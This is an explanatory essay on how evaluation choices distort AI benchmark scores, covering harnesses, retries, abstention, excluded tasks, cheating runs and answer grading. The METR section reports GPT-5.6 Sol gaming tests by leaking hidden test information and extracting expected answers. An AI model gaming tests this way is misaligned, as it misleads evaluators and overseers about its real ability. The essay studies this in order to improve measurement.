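GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ mainly because of what information the model could keep from one move to the next. The benchmark consists of turn-based games on a coloured grid. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by making moves. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, defines the score for a level as the ratio of the human baseline number of actions to the player's number, squared and capped slightly above the human level. A player who needs ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1%.

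Retries are part of the game, and they lower the score. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that a player can restart the current level at any time, but the restart counts as an action. If the baseline is 10 actions and an agent loses after 10, restarts, and wins with 10 more, it has used 21 actions and scores 23% for the level. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human action count, at which point a win would earn only 4%.

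The game also gives the model feedback after each action, showing it the new screen and the number of the level it is on. According to OpenAI, models never see their score and don't know how ARC Prize will calculate it.

With the Standard harness, the model's reply to each turn carries over to the next, so the model can write notes to itself. Astra's notes were terse, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The private reasoning behind each reply does not carry over. OpenAI examined the official harness in July 2026 and found that it also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

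For Astra, the Provider Adapter harness adds two OpenAI features. One preserves the hidden reasoning between requests, and the other, compaction, replaces a long conversation with a summary. Neither adds information about the games.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness, on games that it keeps off the public web:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
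|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two well-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best for each harness and come from different effort levels. ARC Prize uses a single run per setting, so the 1.3-point difference between 98.6% and 99.9% may well be noise. The gap between the harnesses is far too large and consistent to be noise. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens.

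OpenAI wrote on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The results table listed this alongside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI disclosed that Astra ran with the company's own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance", and said the changes did not target this benchmark. The footnote mentioned no such change for the other two models, and the table omitted the 62.7%. TNW reports that the draft sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which matches the adapter result at max effort.

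ARC Prize compares models using the Standard harness because it gives every model the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way, deciding for itself what to write down. Its policy in March was stricter and excluded all harnesses from the official leaderboard. It cited a harness built by researchers at Duke University, which raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that such results reflected the cleverness of the harness's designers.

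That evidence doesn't count for much against the Provider Adapter, because the Duke researchers built their harness around a few games, while OpenAI's two settings are general features that any customer can switch on. The settings also worked across nearly all of the hidden games. The March paper had predicted that the most general ideas from harness research would end up in developers' products.

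OpenAI defends the higher figure by saying that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way. Without that reasoning, the model had to work out the game again at every move. OpenAI had made this argument in July about a larger gap, when the same two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, with about a sixth of the output tokens. The human players who set the baseline also kept their thoughts from one move to the next, so the Standard harness is a rather odd handicap for a comparison with people.

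So the 99.9% is good evidence of what Astra can do as OpenAI sells it, but not of its lead over models that ran without the same features. In its own guidance for outside evaluators, published in May, OpenAI asks them to keep the harness and budget fixed in a controlled comparison, or to include a label saying that each system ran in its own optimised set-up. The launch table had a footnote instead of that label. ARC Prize now publishes both results for the models it tests this way and labels each one.

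A harness result on the public games is weaker evidence than either. TNW mentions an Nvidia harness that took Claude Opus 5 from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level, but Banwait lists that 100% as self-reported and on public games. ARC Prize has released a harness that also scores 100% on the public games, by replaying human players' moves.

### What to state about retries

A reader needs to know what triggered the retries behind a score, in enough detail to tell a server that didn't respond from a model that was slow. The reader also needs to know the limit on retries and what information the model received, including whether it saw its earlier answer and whether the retry request itself revealed that the answer was wrong.

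The last item is the total cost, including failed and abandoned attempts. OpenAI asks evaluators to report attempts and retries, time and money, and where possible the expected cost per successful solve. The cost per solve can reveal that retries are going to tasks the model can't do, which the score doesn't show. If every task has a 0.4 chance of success, rerunning each failure once takes 2.5 attempts per solved task on average, the same as with no retries. If half the tasks have a 0.8 chance and the rest have none, the score rises only from 40% to 48%, and each solved task takes 3.3 attempts, because most retries go to the tasks with no chance.

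The total should also include runs at settings other than the one that produced the headline score. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, but it was the best of six adapter runs, which together cost $118,336. ARC Prize published the cost of each, though all twelve runs exceeded the $10,000 per-run limit in its testing policy.

A few lines would be enough to disclose the retries and feedback behind the 66% result in the date test: "We reran requests when the connection dropped and counted timeouts as failures. We sent badly formatted answers back once, asking for a whole number, without indicating whether the answer was right. The 100 questions took 112 attempts, including nine format retries and three reruns, and cost $4.10."

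## Answers, runs and tasks left out of the count

Selection and retries raise a score because more tasks end with a right answer. A smaller denominator can also raise it, as the removal of four questions did in the date test. An evaluator can shrink the denominator by counting only the tasks the system answered, dropping tasks from the test, or keeping the tasks but throwing out some of the runs.

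### Coverage and precision

An abstention occurs when a system returns no answer to a task. Two numbers describe a system that abstains. Coverage is the share of tasks it answers, and precision is the share of its answers that are right. Multiplying them gives the share of all tasks solved:

score = coverage × precision

Suppose the model in the date test, whose first outputs solve 62 of the 100 questions, is now allowed to decline. It leaves 30 questions blank, including 8 that it would have got right. It gets 54 of the remaining 70 right, so its precision is 77%, but its score over all 100 questions falls from 62% to 54%. A report that gave only the 77% would make the model appear to have improved by 15 points, although it solved eight fewer questions.

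Leaving those blanks improves the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is large enough. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses w points and a blank earns nothing, then answering everything scores 62 − 38w and declining the 30 questions scores 54 − 16w. Declining scores higher when w exceeds 8/22, or about 0.36. On a test without penalties, w is zero, so a blank can never score higher than a guess. The third batch of First Proof, by contrast, penalises wrong answers.

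Google DeepMind has published precision figures for Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how one part of the agent writes a solution, a verifier checks it and a third part revises it. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit. Because the verifier is part of the system, a problem that ends without an approved solution is an abstention by the system, not a removal by the evaluator.

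Aletheia answered 29 of 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 98.3% on those 29 and 95.1% on all 30, so the unanswered problem made little difference. On an internal set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the problems and got more than 82% of its answers right. If both figures are close to these limits, it solved about half of the exercises. A reader who compared only the scores on answered problems, 98% and 82%, would think the exercises were somewhat harder than the Olympiad problems, but the score on all problems fell much further, from 95% to about 50%.

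### The 700 Erdős problems

In one week of December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked as open on ErdosProblems.com, Thomas Bloom's catalogue of conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the count at nearly every stage, which few reports of this kind do.

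Aletheia's verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct, a coverage of 30%. Mathematicians then graded them but could not settle on a mark for 12, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 had fundamental flaws and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of those 63 answered a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. The remaining 13 correctly answered the intended problem, and only 4 of them appeared to be new.

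| Counted as a success | Number | Share of 700 problems | Share of 212 answers | Share of 200 gradable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% | 29.7% | 31.5% |
| Correct as intended | 13 | 1.9% | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| Apparently new | 4 | 0.6% | 1.9% | 2.0% |

All nine percentages describe the same week of work, and the largest is 55 times the smallest. The paper's own table gives 31.5% and 6.5%. The 1.9% measures how often giving Aletheia a listed problem produced something useful. For a mathematician deciding whether to spend an afternoon on an answer from the agent, the relevant figure is 6.5%.

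The 31.5% is the share of answers whose mathematics was correct, even if they addressed the wrong question. It does not simply overstate the model's ability, because some of the 50 misdirected answers were hardly the model's fault. Aletheia had not received the conventions that Bloom's site sets out, so it often chose a different, valid meaning for a technical term. In other cases the site had copied a problem wrongly, or Erdős himself had misstated it. If the prompt had included the conventions, some of the 50 might have been counted with the 13.

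Leaving out the 12 ambiguous answers matters less than the choice of numerator, but it still affects the result. The share of all 212 answers that were correct as intended could be anywhere from 6.1%, if all 12 were wrong, to 11.8%, if all 12 were right.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), on AI in formal mathematics, argues against reading 13/700 as a success rate for proofs, partly because the 13 cases are of different kinds. In five, Aletheia found an already published solution. In four more, it produced its own solution, and human reviewers then found an earlier published one. Of the remaining four, two are complete solutions and two settle one part of a multi-part problem.

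The other objection is that the 700 problems were not all open. An "open" label on the site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. Aletheia's results show that the label was wrong for at least nine problems. Nobody knows how many of the others already have solutions, so the number of open problems the agent faced is unknown.

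The counts also depend on when they were made. The number of apparently new solutions was once as high as nine. It fell as the team searched the literature, again after outside experts saw the results, and again after publication. *From Solvers to Research* gives five new solutions and eight from the literature, apparently the split before the paper's February 2026 revision changed it to four and nine. Feng and colleagues attribute every decrease to the discovery of earlier work, not to mathematical mistakes, and describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty.

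One of the 13 also involved a second attempt. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to problem 1051, the most interesting of the four new results. Four accepted it, and one rejected it because the model had called an important step "standard" without proving it. They never agreed, so the paper uses the output of another run. The team disclosed the substitution and included both outputs in its log. The count would still be 13 if the first output were accepted, as the majority favored.

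### The case for letting a system decline

A model can write hundreds of candidate proofs in a week, but few people can judge them, and judging each one takes time. Feng and colleagues say that their team could not feasibly evaluate outputs for all 700 problems. Aletheia's verifier reduced the number to review by 70%. The mathematicians then read about 16 answers for each one that correctly solved the problem as intended. Reading all 700 answers would have been as productive only if the other 488 had included about 30 more such solutions.

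That is a good argument for self-filtering in research, where experts have to spend time checking wrong answers. It is weaker in a test with an automatic grader, which can reject them with almost no effort. The Aletheia team also says that the agent's tendency to return no answer made the work with mathematicians more efficient. This is plausible, but the team did not report how much time it saved.

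The argument also has a gap, because nobody graded the 488 solutions that the verifier rejected, and some may have been correct. The 13 is therefore a minimum for what the agent found, and nobody can calculate the filter's recall, the share of correct answers it lets through. If experts had read a random sample of 50 rejected solutions and found none correct, they could have said with 95% confidence that no more than about 6% of the 488, or 29, were correct. That would have been just enough to show that the filter beat choosing solutions to read at random.

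The human graders may also have missed some good answers. Most of the mathematicians were not experts in the relevant fields, and in the first round they prioritized speed over accuracy to narrow the answers to 27 candidates for the specialists.

Precision on one set of tasks is also a poor guide to precision on another. About 98% of the answers the verifier approved were correct on Olympiad-style problems, and more than 82% were correct on the PhD-level exercises. On the Erdős problems, 68.5% of the gradable answers it approved had fundamental flaws. The underlying model differed somewhat between the tests, but the difference seems too small to explain this gap. A developer that advertises that its system "knows when it doesn't know" should therefore specify the tasks for which the claim holds.

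Feng and colleagues say they emphasised the failure counts on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. They point out that claims that AI accelerates science usually rest on the successes alone, and leave out the hours people spend checking wrong answers and looking for earlier versions of right ones. In this project, searching for earlier work and working out what each problem meant together took longer than checking the proofs.

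### Tasks that the evaluator drops

The evaluator decides what to exclude, and the system may never be given the excluded task. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks on which AI developers competed for much of 2025.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a score of 74.9% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, based on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI explains the omission of the other 23 in two slightly different ways. In a note under the chart, it describes them as problems "whose solutions did not reliably pass on our infrastructure", and in a footnote to the results table, as problems that "could not run" there. A model has no chance of passing a task that cannot run, and a reduced chance of passing one whose reference solution passes only some of the time. "Solutions" probably means the benchmark's reference solutions.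 If so, neither wording suggests that OpenAI looked at GPT-5's own results when it chose the 23.

Anthropic left out 11 of the 500 tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes such omissions as fairly common and leaves out 16 tasks itself. Tasks are typically left out because their tests need network access or because their old code clashes with the software versions specified for it. Evaluators can repair these faults in the test environment, as Anthropic did for its later models, which it scored on all 500 tasks.

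A reader can work out how much an exclusion could matter without knowing anything about the excluded tasks. Let the benchmark have n tasks. The evaluator excludes m of them, and the model solves x of the rest. The reported score is x/(n − m). On the excluded tasks the model might have solved none or all, so

x/n ≤ full score ≤ (x + m)/n

If an evaluation leaves out 23 of its 500 tasks and a model solves 358 of the remaining 477, the reported score is 75%. The model's score on all 500 tasks would be between 71.6% (358/500), if it failed all 23 omitted tasks, and 76.2% (381/500), if it solved them all. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of tasks left out, here 23/500 or 4.6 percentage points, however good the model is.

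The reported score usually sits near the top of that range, since strong models solve most tasks. But this doesn't mean that it is too high. If s is the reported score and q is the share of the excluded tasks that the model would have solved, then

reported score − full score = (m/n) × (s − q)

Excluding tasks inflates a model's score only if those tasks are harder for that model than the rest. If a model scores 75% on 477 tasks and would have solved half of the other 23, leaving them out raises its score by about 1.2 points. If it would have solved all 23, leaving them out lowers its score by about 1.2 points.

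Evidence about q is scarce, but Epoch AI found some for the 16 tasks it excluded. On a public leaderboard where those tasks do run, GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on the full set and would have scored 59.8% without the 16. By the formula, it must have solved about 63% of them, so they were about as hard for it as the rest. At least one run on that leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16. In the worst case, a model that solved every other task and none of these would gain 3.2 points from the exclusion. This is one model with one harness, and OpenAI excluded a larger set. Still, the result suggests that excluding tasks for technical faults changes scores much less than the bounds allow.

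The bounds are sometimes enough to show which model scored higher. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* reports 72.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 on all 500 tasks, and notes that OpenAI's scores cover 477. OpenAI's o3 scored 69.1% on those 477. Even if o3 had solved all 23 missing tasks, its full score would have been 70.5%, so the exclusions cannot explain Claude's lead.

GPT-5's 74.9% is less clear-cut because its score on the full set lies between 71.5% and 76.1%, a range that includes both Claude models' scores. To fall behind Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 would have had to solve no more than six of the 23 omitted tasks, which would be surprisingly few if they resemble Epoch AI's 16. The exclusions alone therefore probably did not create its lead. The bounds do not cover differences in harness or noise between runs.

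Because OpenAI published the names of all 23 omitted tasks, anyone with task-by-task results for another model can rescore it on the same 477. The omissions may not have been random. The omitted tasks come from eight of the benchmark's 12 code repositories, and seven are from the plotting library matplotlib. A model that is unusually good or bad at that kind of code could gain or lose more than average from the omissions.

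An exclusion can go unnoticed when scores are compared, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* presents the model's result as the state of the art and refers readers to an appendix for details of the scaffolding. Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a set of third-party notes, gives the score as 63.7% on 489 of the 500 tasks. Counting the 11 missing tasks as failures lowers this to 62.3%, a score Anthropic also published. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 63.8% is 1.5 points above the lower score but only 0.1 points above the higher one.

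The choice also changes how much Anthropic appears to gain from selecting among parallel attempts, which produced the "high compute" score of 70.3%. The gain is 8 points when measured from 62.3%. If the 70.3% also covers only 489 tasks, as the notes imply, the like-for-like gain is 6.6 points.

### Dropping tasks because they are flawed

Evaluators also remove badly made tasks, which is how SWE-bench Verified began. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that three expert software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench in 2024, and that OpenAI kept 500. Such exclusions cause little trouble for later comparisons, because every model gets the same reduced list.

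Looking for flaws is riskier once the results are known. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because o3 did not consistently solve them, and found flaws in at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks). If an evaluator had then deleted those 82, a model that had solved 375 of the 500 tasks, but none of the 82, would have gone from 75% to about 90%.

Part of that rise would be fair, because a model deserves credit for correct repairs that a test wrongly rejects. But a test can also accept a wrong repair. An audit of failures, like a search for faults in failed transcripts, tends to miss errors that helped the model, so deleting only the faulty tasks it finds raises scores. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark instead of deleting those tasks.

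An evaluator can avoid most of this bias by choosing exclusions without looking at any model's results. For example, the evaluator can run the reference solution several times on each task and drop the tasks where it fails. This rule cannot single out the tasks that a favoured model got wrong, though it may still remove tasks that are harder than average.

### Runs thrown out for cheating

An evaluator can keep every task but still discard some runs. In June 2026, this decision changed one model's result by a factor of more than 20.

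The measure was METR's 50% time horizon. METR gives a model a set of software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. The horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

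The model often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and calculated the horizon in three ways:

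| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

By the figure in the first row, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer notes, and behind Claude Mythos Preview, for which METR had estimated at least 16 hours. By the figure in either of the other rows, it was far ahead of both.

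Discarding the suspect runs isn't neutral, because it amounts to assuming that the model would have succeeded in them as often as in the other runs if it hadn't cheated. In an invented example, a model makes 20 runs on a group of long tasks. It succeeds honestly in 3, fails honestly in 5 and cheats in 12. Its success rate is 15% if cheating counts as failure and 75% if cheating counts as success. Discarding the 12 runs leaves 3 successes out of 8, or 38%.

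That assumption could be wrong in either direction. If a model cheats mainly when its honest attempt is going badly, it would probably have failed the discarded runs, and the 38% is too high. But it might also cheat on tasks it could have done honestly, because a shortcut is quicker. In that case even the 38% could be too low, and the 15% certainly would be. The record of a run rarely shows how it would have ended if the model had not cheated.

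Discarding runs also makes a time horizon less reliable because the discarded runs aren't spread evenly across short and long tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR then has to extrapolate from the remaining results, so small differences on the shorter tasks can greatly change the estimate.

Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks and 75% of four-hour tasks, and the evaluator has discarded everything longer. The odds of success are 9 to 1 for the one-hour tasks and 3 to 1 for the four-hour tasks, so they fall to a third when tasks become four times as long. If that pattern continues, the odds are even at 16 hours, which is the 50% horizon. If the model instead solves 80% of the four-hour tasks, the same calculation gives a horizon of 43 hours. At 85%, only ten percentage points above the original rate, it gives about 720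 hours.

This helps to explain METR's interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, whose upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Even with every run included, the test suite provides little evidence about tasks that long. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. The figure of over 270 hours therefore depends on extrapolation as well as on a generous way of counting.

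METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, including the one from its standard rule. The 11.3-hour figure has the narrowest interval, but that interval is calculated as if the rule were correct, so it leaves out the uncertainty about what the cheating runs would have shown. The figure also depends on how much cheating METR detected, because an undetected cheating run counts as an honest success in all three rows. METR adds that the prompts in the harness and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a different horizon for the same model.

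Counting cheating as failure is still a reasonable default. It measures the length of task that the model completes by permitted means under those instructions, which is what someone using the model for work would want to know. It is less suitable for estimating the most the model could do, which is what matters when assessing danger. For that, METR relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research work.

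Repairing the loopholes and rerunning every attempt at the affected tasks would give better evidence than any rule for scoring the old runs.

The three treatments would have given similar results if the model had seldom cheated. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, gentic.news gives second-hand figures of about 5.7 hours when cheating counts as failure and 13 hours when it counts as success. The ratio between them is just over two, compared with at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

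## Extracting and grading answers

A count of solved tasks is accurate only if the answers were graded correctly. Software usually does the grading by extracting a final answer from the model's text and comparing it with the key. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) and found that these steps can go badly wrong. One of the benchmarks, RedSage-Bench, reports three measures of the same outputs and doesn't designate any of them as official. The model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its output had to match the key exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

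### From free text to an answer

Evaluators usually find an answer with a regular expression, a text pattern such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. Models phrase their conclusions in many ways, so evaluators often chain several patterns. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a chain of five for multiple-choice tests. If none matches, the code takes the last letter that follows the word "answer" or "correct". A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then reads the question and the response and returns a letter, which overrides the result from the patterns.

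An evaluator can also force the format, as the date test did with its "Answer:" line. On multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can instead ignore the text and compare the probabilities that the model gives to each option. This removes the extraction problem but changes what the test measures, because the model no longer writes anything before it answers. On RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 outscored Gemma-4 by 85.9% to 45.7% when graded on text, but Gemma-4 outscored Qwen3.6 by 86.6% to 59.2% when graded on probabilities.

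After extraction, the code normalises the answer, putting equivalent answers into one form. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a wind-speed problem whose exact answer is the cube root of 2048, or about 12.699. The paper's model gave answers including 12.7, 12.70, 12.6992 and 8∛4. These are the same number, exactly or after rounding, but a plain text comparison would treat them as four different answers. A program that evaluates expressions can handle 8∛4, but somebody still has to decide how much rounding to allow. The answer key was also wrong, giving 12.8. The model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in only 6.3%, so a strict comparison with the key would have rejected the more accurate answer that the model usually gave.

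Format repair goes further than normalisation and changes an answer so that the grader can accept it. Extracting 261 from "261 days" is normalisation. Converting "8 months and 16 days", the model's first answer in the date test, to 261 takes a calculation. If a second model does that calculation during extraction, the score includes the second model's arithmetic and is no longer a raw score. Sending the answer back for reformatting at least leaves the calculation to the model being tested.

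### Right answers that strict rules miss

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a strict rule understates scores, using 36 open models and 15 tests. The rule looked for "Final answer:" and compared the text after it with the answer key. The paper distinguished between answers lost because the code found nothing to extract and answers lost in the comparison. The table gives the resulting change in score, in percentage points.

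| Model and type of task | Extraction | Comparison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, open-form mathematics | −29.0 | −1.4 | −30.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B, finding answers in a passage | 0.0 | −28.7 | −28.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −0.5 | −23.3 | −23.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B, multiple choice | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

On the passage questions, Gemma-3 27B followed the format almost perfectly but still lost 29 points, largely because its answers were wordy. The comparison used ROUGE-L, which measures how much two sequences of words overlap. If the key is "Paris" and the model answers "They signed the treaty in Paris", the score is about 0.29 out of 1, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject this correct answer.

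Such errors also distort rankings. On multiple choice, the strict rule lowered Qwen-3 32B by about 18 places among the 36 models and raised Gemma-3 4B by six. The reference labels came from another model, which saw the question, the answer and the key. Eleven people made 3,212 judgements on a random sample and agreed with the labels 97.5% of the time. Mistakes in the labels could therefore account for a few points, but probably not for 20 or 30.

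Most scores are not this far off. In the cybersecurity audit, the choice of extraction rule affected eight of the ten models, and the median effect was 1.3 points. But a reader who has only the score can't tell whether it is one of the exceptions.

The parse rate, the share of outputs in which the extraction code finds an answer, is a useful warning sign. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) tested models that wrote in compressed language, and some appeared to do better on science and mathematics questions when they wrote less. For one small model, Gemma-4-E4B, the code found an answer in 49% of the longer outputs and 88% of the shorter ones, so part of the apparent improvement came from the extraction code. *CAVEWOMAN* does not report gains where the parse rate for the longer outputs was below 95%, which excludes 45 of the 80 combinations of model, test and condition.

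### Answers that lenient rules supply

A lenient extractor can record an answer that the model never settled on. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with options from A to J. *ABCD* (2026) explains that if earlier patterns fail, the test's standard evaluation code falls back to the last standalone capital letter from A to J in the text. This fallback records a response ending in "it could be B or C" as answer C, and a response ending in "so I give up" as answer I.

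*ABCD* uses different fallbacks, but chooses an answer at random if the model produces none. With ten options, a random choice is right 10% of the time, so if the code could read only 70% of a model's outputs and guessed the rest, the guesses would add 3 points to the model's score.

Some code also treats questions differently depending on the answer key. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes a step in the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models. If the key is a letter from A to E and the extracted answer is not, the code looks for a letter in the text. This gives multiple-choice questions a second chance at extraction that other questions don't get, though it doesn't reveal which letter is right.

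Lenient extraction rules can lower scores too. On one cybersecurity benchmark, Primus-Merged wrote explanations where the test expected a letter, and the code took the first option letter in each explanation as the answer. The model scored 48 points below its peers. When code finds no clear answer, it should record that, so the evaluator can count such outputs and read a few of them.

### Training gains and mismeasured baselines

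Extraction errors matter most in comparisons of a model before and after training. If the untrained model often gives its answer in a format the code can't extract, training that only fixes the format will appear to improve reasoning.

In 2025 several papers reported large improvements from reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model for answers that a program marks as correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the MATH-500 mathematics test even with random rewards, compared with 28.8 points with correct rewards. Wang and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem and raised its score on the same test from 36.0% to 73.6%.

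Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers of this kind. Most, including both of these, reported a far lower score for the untrained model than Qwen's own releases or standardised re-evaluations had. Chandak and colleagues pointed to prompt formats, answer parsing, temperature settings and output length limits as likely causes. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did when measured properly. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes that prompt format can substantially shift the Qwen mathematics models' starting scores.

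*Spurious Rewards* reported a baseline score of about 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the re-evaluation that Chandak and colleagues relied on gave 64.3%. Against the higher baseline, the gain from random rewards falls from 21 points to about 6, and the gain from rewarding format alone falls from 16.4 points to about 1.

That subtraction isn't quite fair, as one reader objected in the discussion that followed, because it takes the score before training from one set-up and the score after training from another. A better set-up might have raised both scores. The critics agreed that all the models should go through the same evaluation, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. The reader concluded that the papers offered too little evidence for their claims. The numbers support that conclusion, but they don't show that the claims are false.

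The re-evaluation did run some other models and their baselines through the same code. Three reinforcement-learning methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 12 to 15 points, so training can produce real gains on that test. But Open-RS, a small model whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, did not improve significantly over its baseline.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that format fixing may explain most of the improvement from some single examples and a similarly large part of the improvement from the full training set, though they argue that other examples do more than fix formatting. They also raised the 1.5B model's score by 27.4 points with training that only encouraged varied outputs and never rewarded a correct answer. It's hard to see how that training could have taught the model mathematics.

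Besides format, earlier exposure to the test problems might explain the random-reward results. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. This suggests that the Qwen model had seen many of the problems in training. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings.

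### What graders get wrong

An exact match or a set of tests can grade many tasks, but answers that allow many wordings need a model or a person.

A model grader with access to the answer key usually beats a strict rule, but its accuracy depends on the model and the task. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that Qwen-3 14B agreed with the reference labels on 98.6% of answers, compared with 88.1% for the strict rule. On SQuAD-v2, which asks questions about a passage, the figures were 81.1% and 72.3%. The smallest Qwen-3 model agreed with the labels on only 50.2% of MMLU answers, which is about chance level. Readers therefore can't judge how accurate the grading was from a report that mentions only "a model grader".

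Proofs are harder to grade because there is no short answer to compare. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50% accurate at grading Olympiad proofs. The paper's own system checks each proof several times and accepts it only if it passes every time. More runs catch more errors but also reject more correct proofs. If each run wrongly rejected 5% of correct proofs, independently of the others, eight runs would reject 34% of them.

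Human experts can also disagree about whether a proof is correct, as they did in First Proof.

### Rechecking only the failures

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The grader marks 10% of the right answers wrong, so it passes 54, and it passes 5% of the 40 wrong answers, which is 2. The resulting score is 56. The developer then asks people to recheck some of the results, and they make no mistakes.

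| Answers rechecked | Right answers counted | Wrong answers counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 2 | 56 |
| The 44 failures | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| The 56 passes | 54 | 0 | 54 |
| All 100 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Rechecking only the failures corrects six answers that were wrongly failed but leaves two that were wrongly passed, so the final score is too high. Every correction was justified, and the developer may have acted in good faith, since failures are the natural place to look for grader errors. But this kind of review can only raise a score. If a rival with an equally good model publishes its unreviewed score of 56, the two models will appear to be 6 points apart.

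Checking a random sample of both groups takes less work than checking everything and avoids the bias. If reviewers read half of each group, they should find about one undeserved pass among 28 passes and three missed right answers among 22 failures. Doubling these counts gives an estimate of 56 − 2 + 6 = 60, although a sample this small could easily be off by a few points.

An evaluator can also correct the score with a formula. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a grader by its sensitivity, the share of right answers it passes, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. Both people and the grader mark a sample of answers, which gives an estimate of each. The reported score is the sum of the deserved and undeserved passes:

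reported = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true score gives

true = (reported + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

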